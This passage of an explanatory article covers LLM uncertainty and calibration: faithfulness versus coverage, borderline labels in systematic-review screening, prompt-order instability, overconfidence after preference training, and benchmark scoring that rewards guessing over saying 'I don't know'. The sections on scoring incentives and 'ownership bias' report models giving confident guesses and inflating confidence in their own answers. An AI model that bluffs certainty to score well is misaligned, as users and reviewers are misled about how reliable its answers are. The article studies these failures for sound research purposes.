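If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination (r = 0.0147), a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a 40-sentence note has a 45% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because errors tend to occur together. In the TikTok study, the faulty responses contained an average of three hallucinations each. Even so, a system with hallucinations in 1.47% of its sentences could be similar in quality to one with hallucinations in 30% of its responses.

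### A perfect score for a misleading summary

Benchmarks of faithfulness test whether a model's summary stays within the text it received. A common approach is to split the summary into separate statements and check each against the source:

faithfulness = statements that the source supports / all statements in the summary

Suppose a model summarises the contract file in three statements: the company buys parts under a 2023 contract, the contract has a notice period of 30 days, and two later emails quote the same figure. The file supports all three, so the summary gets a perfect score of 1. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that the notice period may be 60 days.

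A better summary could score lower. Suppose it mentions the amendment and the missing signature page, and gives the notice period as 30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed. That conclusion comes from reading several records together, so a checker that looks for one supporting passage per statement may mark it as unsupported.

A test of faithfulness can understate the errors a model makes with contradictory records if it supplies only one consistent document at a time, because the model then cannot merge two sources wrongly or choose between conflicting statements. A model could do well on hundreds of such documents and still write a confident summary of the contract file that gives a 30-day notice period.

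Catching omissions requires a second measure:

coverage = needed points in the summary / all needed points

For the contract file, the reader might need three points: the 30-day clause, the 60-day amendment and the missing signature page. The three-statement summary includes only the first, so its coverage is 1/3 even though it is perfectly faithful. Coverage is harder to measure than faithfulness because someone first has to read the whole file and decide what the reader needs.

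## Classification: what happens to borderline records

A summary can mention that a signature page is missing, but a category label can't. Suppose the company in the invented example wants a list of all its contracts with long notice periods. It gives a model each contract file and asks for one of two labels, "long notice (60 days or more)" or "short notice". Its contract with the parts supplier is a borderline record, meaning that competent people would disagree about its label or that it lies at the edge of a category's definition.

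### From two scores to one label

The category definitions and the record go into the context together, and the model scores the possible next tokens as usual. If practically all the probability falls on two labels, the softmax function simplifies to:

P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Here g is the score for "short notice" minus the score for "long notice". Suppose a simple contract with a signed 30-day clause has a g of 6, and the file with the unsigned amendment has a g of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). The probability of "short notice" is then 0.998 for the contract and 0.52 for the file. Greedy decoding labels both "short notice", so the column of labels doesn't distinguish them, and someone who searches it for long notice periods won't find the file. With sampling, the file would be labelled "long notice" in nearly half of all runs, but each run would still show only one label.

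### Why a record can be hard to label

A probability near 0.5 can have at least three causes. The category may be ambiguous. Two months' notice in another contract, for example, is between 59 and 62 days depending on the date, and the definition doesn't say how to count months. The record may lack the deciding fact, as the supplier's file lacks the signature page. Or the model may be bad at the task. A contract with nine weeks' notice is clearly long, since nine weeks is 63 days, and a competent model wouldn't give it a probability near 0.5. An ambiguous category needs a better definition, a missing fact needs someone to look for it, and a weak model needs replacing or checking.

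All of these occur in systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question. They screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts against written criteria and read the full text of those that pass. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined 108 disagreements between models and researchers across six software engineering reviews. The models were mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Adding up the paper's table by cause gives 19 disagreements over the boundary of a term, 13 over abstracts that omitted information and 67 in which the model misjudged what the paper was about. (The rest were human errors and problems with combining criteria.)

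The division isn't clear-cut, because 23 of those 67 cases involved a paper on a neighbouring topic, and how central a topic has to be for a paper to be included is partly a question of definition. Some errors were obvious, though. One model included a study of diabetes management in a review of participation in open-source projects because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

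One model can also interpret a phrase too broadly while another interprets it too narrowly. In one review, the researcher wanted studies conducted in the "software industry" and chose 33 of 445 papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini together would have included 228. Gemini treated almost any claim of industrial relevance as a sign that a study qualified. But one of the models rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry.

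Asking a model the same question several times can help identify why it is uncertain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each question ten times. When the answers varied a lot, a second model used them to judge whether the question was ambiguous, the first model lacked knowledge, or both. For example, some answers to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" named Robert Borden and others named Arthur Meighen. The question is ambiguous because Meighen replaced Borden that July. Clarifying the questions greatly reduced the variation in answers to ambiguous questions but had little effect when the model lacked knowledge.

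Comparing repeated answers could work for labels if the model also gives its reasons, because the labels alone don't show why the answers differ. For example, if the model answers "short" seven times and "long" three times, and all three explanations for "long" assume the parties signed the amendment, that assumption explains the disagreement. The method misses any error that the model repeats every time, like the biased answers in van Buuren's experiment.

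### How an average hides the margin

Suppose the company has 1,000 contracts, of which 900 are clear and 100 are borderline. The model labels 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the borderline ones correctly:

(900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 94.2%

The model makes 58 errors, 40 of them on borderline contracts. These contracts make up a tenth of the collection but account for about 69% of the errors, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Overall accuracy also depends on the share of borderline contracts. If 300 of the 1,000 contracts were borderline, the same model's accuracy would be 86.6%.

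Overall accuracy is even less informative when one label is rare, as it is in screening, where most papers are irrelevant. Two other measures help:

recall = relevant papers selected / all relevant papers

precision = relevant papers selected / all papers selected

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested nine models on 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews, which had included 4,197 of them as relevant. Seven older models had an average accuracy of 86.7%, and two newer ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, averaged 86.9%. A program that rejected every paper would have scored 87.8%. The older models missed an average of 47% of the relevant papers and the newer ones 51%. GPT-4o missed the fewest (34%), but 60% of the papers it selected were irrelevant.

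Results varied more between reviews than between models. On average, the models missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. Huotala and colleagues also ran eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 papers. The correlation between the models' decisions and the reviewers', where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose only from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, so this may not be their best performance.

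Some of the missed papers were probably impossible to judge correctly, because certain criteria depend on facts that an abstract doesn't contain. The 51% therefore probably reflects missing information as well as poor judgment. In both cases, someone who relies on the selection misses relevant papers.

The nine models mostly agreed with each other (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but this is only limited evidence that they were right, because most papers are easy to reject and models with similar training can make the same mistakes. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models* (2026) proposes accepting a decision when three models agree and sending the rest to people. This is a sensible way to find contested papers, but it misses any error that all three models share.

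### Disclosure and matching records

The same arithmetic applies to legal disclosure, in which a party to a lawsuit has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, but here errors in both directions can be serious. Missing a relevant document may breach the party's duty, while handing over a privileged one, such as confidential legal advice, can be hard to undo. An email in which a manager forwards a lawyer's advice along with a sales forecast is borderline for both relevance and privilege, and a single label such as "disclose" would not show that either was in doubt.

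Record matching, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing, has an even more extreme imbalance. A thousand supplier records make 499,500 possible pairs. If 500 of those pairs are true matches, a program that always answers "different" is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the matches. Hard pairs include "Hartley Components Ltd" and "Hartley Components (UK) Ltd", two invented companies at similar addresses, when one record lacks the registration number that would tell them apart. A wrong "same" can merge the two companies' files, and a later question about one company's notice terms might then return the other's. The screening results above don't show how often models make such errors, which will depend on the data.

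### Texts that divide people

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, but people may not agree on one for borderline records. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) therefore compares models with people without assuming that either is right. The three researchers, all doctoral students, drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They and 13 models each labelled the texts using the same codebook, which is a set of written rules for assigning labels.

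Pairs of human labellers agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but only 53.3% of the time on whether it contained emotive rhetoric, which is close to the 50% expected from tossing coins. Except for Mistral 7B, the oldest model, the models agreed with the human labellers roughly as well as the labellers agreed with each other.

The models disagreed with people more often on texts where people also disagreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person's labels, sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed, and compared the models' labels with those they had set aside. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched that person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't. With only two possible labels, the person set aside had to match one of the other two when they disagreed,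 so the 66% is how often the models chose the majority label in a two-to-one split.

The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. The measure was:

disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that choose a given label. In the same seven tasks, the average was 0.075 when the three people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. (For comparison, two dissenters among 13 models give 0.26.)

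The three people had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so experienced coders might agree more often. But the result is good evidence that disagreement between models can be a sign that a record is hard for people too.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single model's confidence follows human disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions on court opinions when human annotators agreed less. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states the opposite conclusion for emotions in its title. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), Kulmizev and colleagues found that the spread of model labels only partly matched human disagreement, and that the match varied between models.

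One way to test this is to compare the variance of the annotators' labels with that of the model's predictions. If a share p of annotators choose a label, or a model gives it probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Six lawyers out of ten choosing "long notice" gives 0.24, while a model with a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01. The model agrees with the majority but shows almost none of the lawyers' disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), which uses this kind of comparison, notes that training optimises models to predict the majority label, especially when it rewards verifiable answers. Such training does little to teach a model to give a six-to-four split a probability of 0.6.

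### The same record with a different prompt

Nakamura and colleagues also found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt changed the labels of contested texts more than those of clear ones. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how large such effects can be. They asked ten models to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", with 25 rated examples in the prompt. They then reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and changed the examples to match.

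The reversal should make no difference once the numbers are converted back, but it changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the ratings, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick at the high end. The position of the examples could matter much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its ratings depending on whether the examples came before the sentence, after it or on both sides.

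If a model samples its answers, some will vary even when the prompt stays the same. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings when Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, and 10% when they reversed the numbers. Reversal clearly changed more ratings than repetition did for six of the ten models. For the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (16% against 21%), the difference could be due to chance.

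A five-point scale involves many close choices, such as "negative" against "very negative", so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a clear choice between two labels. In further tests, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, using fewer categories was the only change that consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Cutting the instructions to a minimum lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points but raised the share of ratings that changed on reversal by 48.8 points. Checking a model's accuracy with one prompt can therefore miss serious instability.

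Small models' classifications can be unstable even with only two categories. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether content breaks a policy, then swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of ethics cases, the swap reduced the share of acceptable items that Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but increased the share of bad items it missed from 6% to 46%. On another set, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of acceptable items with the original prompt, 33% after the swap and 49% with a reworded policy. Qwen2.5-7B's results changed much less.

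Replacing the model can change labels too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the items in one dataset. If the company changes its prompt or model halfway through the archive, some contracts may get different labels for that reason alone.

### When every score is close to 100%

It is hard to find borderline contracts by looking for low confidence if the scores bunch together near the top. Suppose a model states a confidence of 95% for 850 contracts and 90% for the other 150, and the company has time to check only 50. The scores can't narrow the choice to 50, because the 150 lowest are tied. Stated confidence often bunches this way, as it did with the small Qwen2.5 models described earlier.

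Token probabilities bunch together for a different reason. In the formula for two labels, a gap of 6 between the scores gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.9975, and a gap of 8 gives it 0.9997. Both round to 1.00, although the second gap is a good deal larger. The unrounded values can still rank the records, but a cut-off between them has to be very precise, and a small change to the prompt could easily move records across it.

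There is good evidence that token probabilities can help separate right answers from wrong ones even when they are too high. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. The probability of that letter was usually too high, but it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation and is 0.5 at chance, ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models tended to show better separation but were not better calibrated.

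The models Plaut and colleagues tested are now old, and they chose only questions with exactly one correct answer. Their result is about errors caused by a model's lack of knowledge or skill, so it doesn't show that a low probability would identify a contract with an ambiguous clause or a missing page. In the health study described earlier, confidence did not separate wrong answers from right ones at all when the model had only a misleading page.

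### When a firm label is right

A confident answer can be right for a borderline record. If the company's coding rules count an amendment only when the file shows both signatures, the supplier's file belongs under "short notice", and a model that gives this label with 99% confidence is applying the rules correctly. The label describes what the file proves under those rules, which may differ from what the parties agreed.

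Clearer rules can remove a lot of disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer rules. The benefit can also be smaller. When Huotala and colleagues split up compound criteria, spelled out abbreviations and removed criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, recall improved only slightly.

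Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into one category may raise agreement while making the results less valid. For example, if the parties did sign the amendment and someone lost the page, everyone who follows the company's rule will agree on the wrong notice period. Such an error may be acceptable in a rough count of contracts, but not for deciding when to send a termination letter.

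### Adding an "unclear" category

An "unclear" label is most useful when the deciding fact exists but isn't in the record. In *Linguistic Polarity and Decision Architecture in Large Language Model–Based Abstract Screening* (2026), Behrouzian, Meleti and colleagues had GPT-5.1 screen 1,000 abstracts, 50 of which belonged in a published review of treatments for gum disease and inflammation around dental implants. The model checked four criteria in turn and had to answer "include" or "exclude" for each, even if the abstract lacked the information. A single "exclude" permanently removed the paper. The researchers wrote the criteria in five versions meant to be logically equivalent, one phrased positively and four using exclusion or negation.

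The model could then answer each criterion with "yes" (2 points), "unclear" (1 point) or "no" (0 points), and papers whose total reached a cut-off were selected.

| Wording of the criteria | Accuracy, forced choice | Recall, forced choice | Recall, with "unclear" | Precision, forced choice | Precision, with "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.5% | 72% | 96% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Negated predicate | 94.8% | 52% | 86% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
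| Double negation | 95.3% | 44% | 98% | 53.7% | 46.7% |
| Exclusion by opposite term | 95.9% | 40% | 94% | 64.5% | 6.8% |
| Negated verb | 95.6% | 32% | 94% | 61.5% | 7.5% |

With the forced choice, changing the wording lost up to 20 more of the 50 relevant papers, while accuracy stayed near the 95% that a program would get by rejecting everything. Most of the lost papers failed the criterion that participants be adults. The abstracts often didn't give an age, and the model seems to have treated silence as failure. (Huotala and colleagues describe the effect of the "unclear" option the other way round, but the preprint's figures show that recall rose with every wording.)

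The new label can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Behrouzian and colleagues also stopped rejecting papers for a single failed criterion, used a total score instead, and chose the cut-offs to give high recall. Three of the cut-offs were 6 out of 8, which a paper can reach with three "yes" answers and a clear "no". With two of the wordings, the gain in recall was nearly useless. At a precision of 6.8%, finding 47 relevant papers means reading about 690, and picking at random would give a precision of 5%.

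Models can also use "unclear" too much or too little. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, the models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and most of their disagreements with annotators seemed to come from avoiding a definite answer rather than from reaching the opposite one. By contrast, most models in the source credibility experiments described earlier gave little weight to "Can't be answered", even when it was the right choice. The company should therefore test the label on some contracts that are obviously clear and some that are obviously unclear before relying on it. Separate labels for "definition unclear" and "document missing" would also help, since different people would deal with them.

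Records marked as ambiguous can also make a count more honest. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range:

lowest share = clear records with the label / all records

highest share = (clear records with the label + ambiguous records) / all records

If 100 of 1,000 contracts are ambiguous and 270 of the 900 clear ones have long notice periods, the share of all contracts with long notice periods is between 27% and 37%. Marking an ambiguous contract as clear makes this range too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a record as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

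## Why the written answer sounds certain

If a model is given a contract file with two different notice periods, its internal state may carry some trace of the disagreement even when it answers only "30 days". The disagreement can be missing from the answer for several reasons. Training may favour definite answers. The model may not represent the contradiction internally, or the representation may have too little influence to change the answer. Decoding then selects one of several possible answers, which the model may state without a hedge. Researchers have tested some of these steps directly, but parts of the explanation are still inference.

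### Three birthdays for one person

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Base models are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should have this effect. Pretraining penalises a model for giving the actual text a low probability. If the model systematically gave too much probability to the outputs it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training should already have made that correction.

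A model's uncertainty can be present in its probabilities without appearing in its text. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The three answers together show that the model was guessing, but someone who saw only one of them would not have been able to tell.

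Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model must make certain errors. They compare writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − valid answers / wrong answers − calibration gap

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, it can judge whether a proposed date is right no better than a coin toss, so its misjudgement rate is 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With no calibration gap, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99%. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

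This proof covers facts that a model has to recall from training. The notice periods are in the context, so post-training matters more for the contract file.

### What preference training changes

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that sound sure, this training rewards assertive wording. Someone who hasn't read the contract file may well prefer "The notice period is 30 days" to a longer reply about a missing signature.

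The early evidence comes from models that are now old. OpenAI's 2023 plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting.

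A temperature setting can help, as an invented example shows. If "30" scores 1 point higher than "60" and no other token matters, "30" has a probability of 0.73. If training doubles the gap to 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88, and dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 brings it back to 0.73. In a case like this, training has exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved the information about which answers are doubtful.

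Newer studies of open models also find that calibration gets worse after preference training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares successive training stages in four families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training than after the preceding stage, in which models learn from example replies. Moon describes the comparison as observational, and the preference data for all four families come from effectively only two sources.

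Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, wanted to know how much of the problem comes from the chat format, which divides a text into the user's turns and the model's. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. These are averages of their published results, with ECE calculated over all four options for each question:

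| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat format slightly increased both effects. The comparison treats post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the loss of calibration came from training on preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to a possible mechanism, citing Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often gave higher scores to high-confidence replies whether or not they were correct.

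These calibration measurements are fairly good evidence that post-training makes a model's probabilities overconfident, but they don't test whether it also makes the model's wording more assertive.

### When a guess costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models also encourages them to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with a p above 0 has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

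They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering becomes:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering pays if this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives:

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

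| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues point out that adding a search system doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing conclusive. With contradictory records, ordinary scoring can be even worse than they describe. If a benchmark's answer key for the contract question is "30 days", a grader may well give 0 to the correct answer, "30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed".

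### Objections and later tests

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It makes this point in *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, in reply to the objection that changing the scoring can't get rid of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary system that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system never hallucinates, but it is not a calibrated base model, so their proof doesn't apply to it.

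They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, and the best answer to the contract question is conditional. They exclude questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt.

The argument's bigger weakness is that it shows which behaviour earns the highest benchmark score, but not that benchmarks cause real models to guess. Developers can train a model with different scoring from the public benchmarks. Still, Kirichenko and colleagues' results with Tülu 3, described earlier, offer the argument some support, because the model abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

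Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. According to Moon, it includes a test in which four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains would have.

Moon put a similar rule in the prompts for 12 small open models (three training stages from each of the four families). At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 also scored lower than a model that always abstains. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule should abstain at least as often at the higher threshold.

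Moon tested whether the models had failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. They were given the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to submit it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They were apparently responding to being offered the words "I abstain" rather than to the consequences of an error.

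Moon cites two results from other researchers that show a similar lack of precision. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that models' decisions depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for an error. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%, so models can also abstain too much.

These results suggest that stating a scoring rule in a prompt isn't enough, at least for small models. They don't test Kalai and colleagues' main proposal, which is to change the benchmarks that developers want their models to do well on.

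### When the only record is misleading

Training can't explain every case of unwarranted confidence, because sometimes the context contains no evidence against a wrong answer. In Han and colleagues' health study, described earlier, models that saw only an incorrect web page got most questions wrong but remained confident. This may be because a model's probabilities measure how well an answer fits the text before it, and the wrong answer fits the incorrect page very well.

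A model can also follow false evidence when true evidence is available, so its answer can match its sources closely and still be wrong. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on texts that mix true evidence with misinformation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness score, with 89.9% of its statements supported by the supplied evidence, but only 38.6% of its answers were correct, the second-lowest result. The test did not measure confidence.

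Misleading text doesn't always sway a model. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) describes attempts to change four models' positions on 12 health claims by varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models varied considerably in how easily they shifted, but none was much affected when the claim was clearly false. A false notice period is more dangerous because nothing a model learned in training would make "90 days" look absurd.

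### Does the model register the contradiction?

When the context contains both sides, there should be something for the model to notice. Kurfalı and Östling set out three hypotheses about why the conflict doesn't reach the answer. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers (activations) for every token, so the hypotheses predict different things about the layers:

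| Hypothesis | What the activations should show for the contract file |
|---|---|
| The model never represents the conflict | Nothing that distinguishes a file with two notice periods from a consistent one |
| The model represents the conflict but loses it | A difference in earlier layers that fades in later ones |
| The model represents the conflict, but something overrides it | A difference that lasts, while repetition, position, spelling or language decides the answer |

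Kurfalı and Östling list these as questions for future work and have not tested them. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish texts containing a conflict from consistent versions. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For most of the six types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts over dates were detectable in earlier layers, and those involving misinformation or several steps of reasoning in later ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar patterns.

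This makes it likely that these two models represent the conflict at least some of the time. It doesn't prove that they use the information, because a probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the answer. The probe may also have picked up some other difference between the two versions, such as their style, since GPT-5 helped write the conflicting evidence or add dates in about 30% of the dataset.

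For conflicts between opinions, the probe did best in the middle layers and worse in later ones, which fits the idea that a model can lose the signal. Other results better fit the idea that a model can override the signal. At every layer, Llama's activations for the combined evidence were shifted towards its activations for the first piece alone. When Llama summarised texts about different people or things with the same name, the first piece accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence on the summary. An even share would be about a third, since these texts contain about three pieces on average.

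Yang and colleagues then tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They calculated the average direction from the activations for the combined evidence to the midpoint of those for each piece alone, and shifted the activations slightly in that direction as the model wrote. Llama's accuracy on questions about conflicting dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. This is experimental evidence that how a model combines evidence internally affects its answer.

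It is weaker evidence that position had been overriding a conflict signal. A different method, which only increases a model's reliance on the context, raised the same score to 34.7%. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on these questions rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%, and its summaries of evidence at different levels of detail became slightly less balanced. Kurfalı and Östling also found no general advantage for the first statement, so the preference may depend on the task.

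Research on other kinds of conflict doesn't settle the matter. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines GPT2-XL, a much older model, after training on contradictory facts. The model's uncertainty did not differ from that of a version trained on clean data until layer 40 of 48, which suggests that it had formed its answer before the conflict had any effect. But those facts were in the model's memory, not in its context. *Confident but Conflicted* reports that two measures of internal uncertainty were associated with whether two open models changed their position. That conflict was between a model's existing view and new evidence, and the association doesn't show that the uncertainty caused the change.

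It seems most plausible that the models Yang and colleagues tested represent the conflict and then override it, but the evidence doesn't rule out that they lose it in their later layers. In Östling and Kurfalı's test, GPT-5.2 gave both names far more often without the instruction to reply with only one, which also suggests that it could often use both statements.

No result here shows whether a model with a strong internal signal of conflict is more likely to mention the conflict. Activation patching, which Kurfalı and Östling plan to use, is one way to investigate this. A researcher copies activations from a run with contradictory records into a run with consistent ones, then checks whether the answer changes. If patching the later layers made the model mention a disagreement, those layers would contain a signal that can affect the wording.

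### From several possible answers to one

Even if doubt remains in the token probabilities, decoding can hide it. In the earlier example, the reader sees "30" but not the 0.27 probability of "60". This loss follows from the arithmetic alone.

Decoding can't fully explain why the answer sounds certain. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, yet can express doubt. Decoding leaves out the alternative answer when training has made a single firm answer more probable than a sentence that mentions both answers. It is still unclear how much of the apparent certainty comes from decoding and how much from training.

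### How much a hedge conveys

Sometimes the answer does contain a hedge, such as "probably" or "it is possible that". Earlier studies judged hedges by how people read them, and found that the hedges often didn't match how much the model's answers agreed across repeated samples. Even in Liu and Cohan's more generous test, described earlier, the level of agreement that went with a hedge varied between datasets.

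They also checked whether the hedges ranked in the same order on every dataset, so that "probably", for instance, always went with more agreement than "possibly". For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. But these rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a sentence has a hedge therefore seems to be more informative than which hedge it has, though the pattern didn't hold for every model (Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 0.78).

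The meaning of a hedge also depended on how hard the questions were. When GPT-5 used a given hedge, its answers tended to agree more on datasets where it was more accurate (average correlation 0.63). The same "perhaps" could accompany fairly stable answers to easy questions and much less stable answers to hard ones.

Liu and Cohan's prompts told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often models hedge without being asked. Any hedge about the contract file's notice period is a good reason to open the records, but a reader shouldn't infer a probability from the word.

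### Asking a model about its own answer

A reader who doubts an unhedged answer may ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was in the answer. On average, the six open models stated a confidence 18.1 percentage points higher when the answer was in their own turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, it was 11.2 points.

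Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias, but in the main experiment they placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options it would not have chosen. One version also said "your answer" where the other said "the answer". The experiment therefore shows that the way the conversation presents an answer affects confidence. It does not show whether the models would respond differently to answers they had actually chosen. In further tests on mathematics and open-ended questions, the gap was again positive on average.

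The models were overconfident whether an answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and about 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated percentages by 0.179, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at identifying errors. Three of each question's four options are wrong, so lowering an overconfident model's confidence in all four can alone reduce ECE. The researchers also saw no clear separation between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers.

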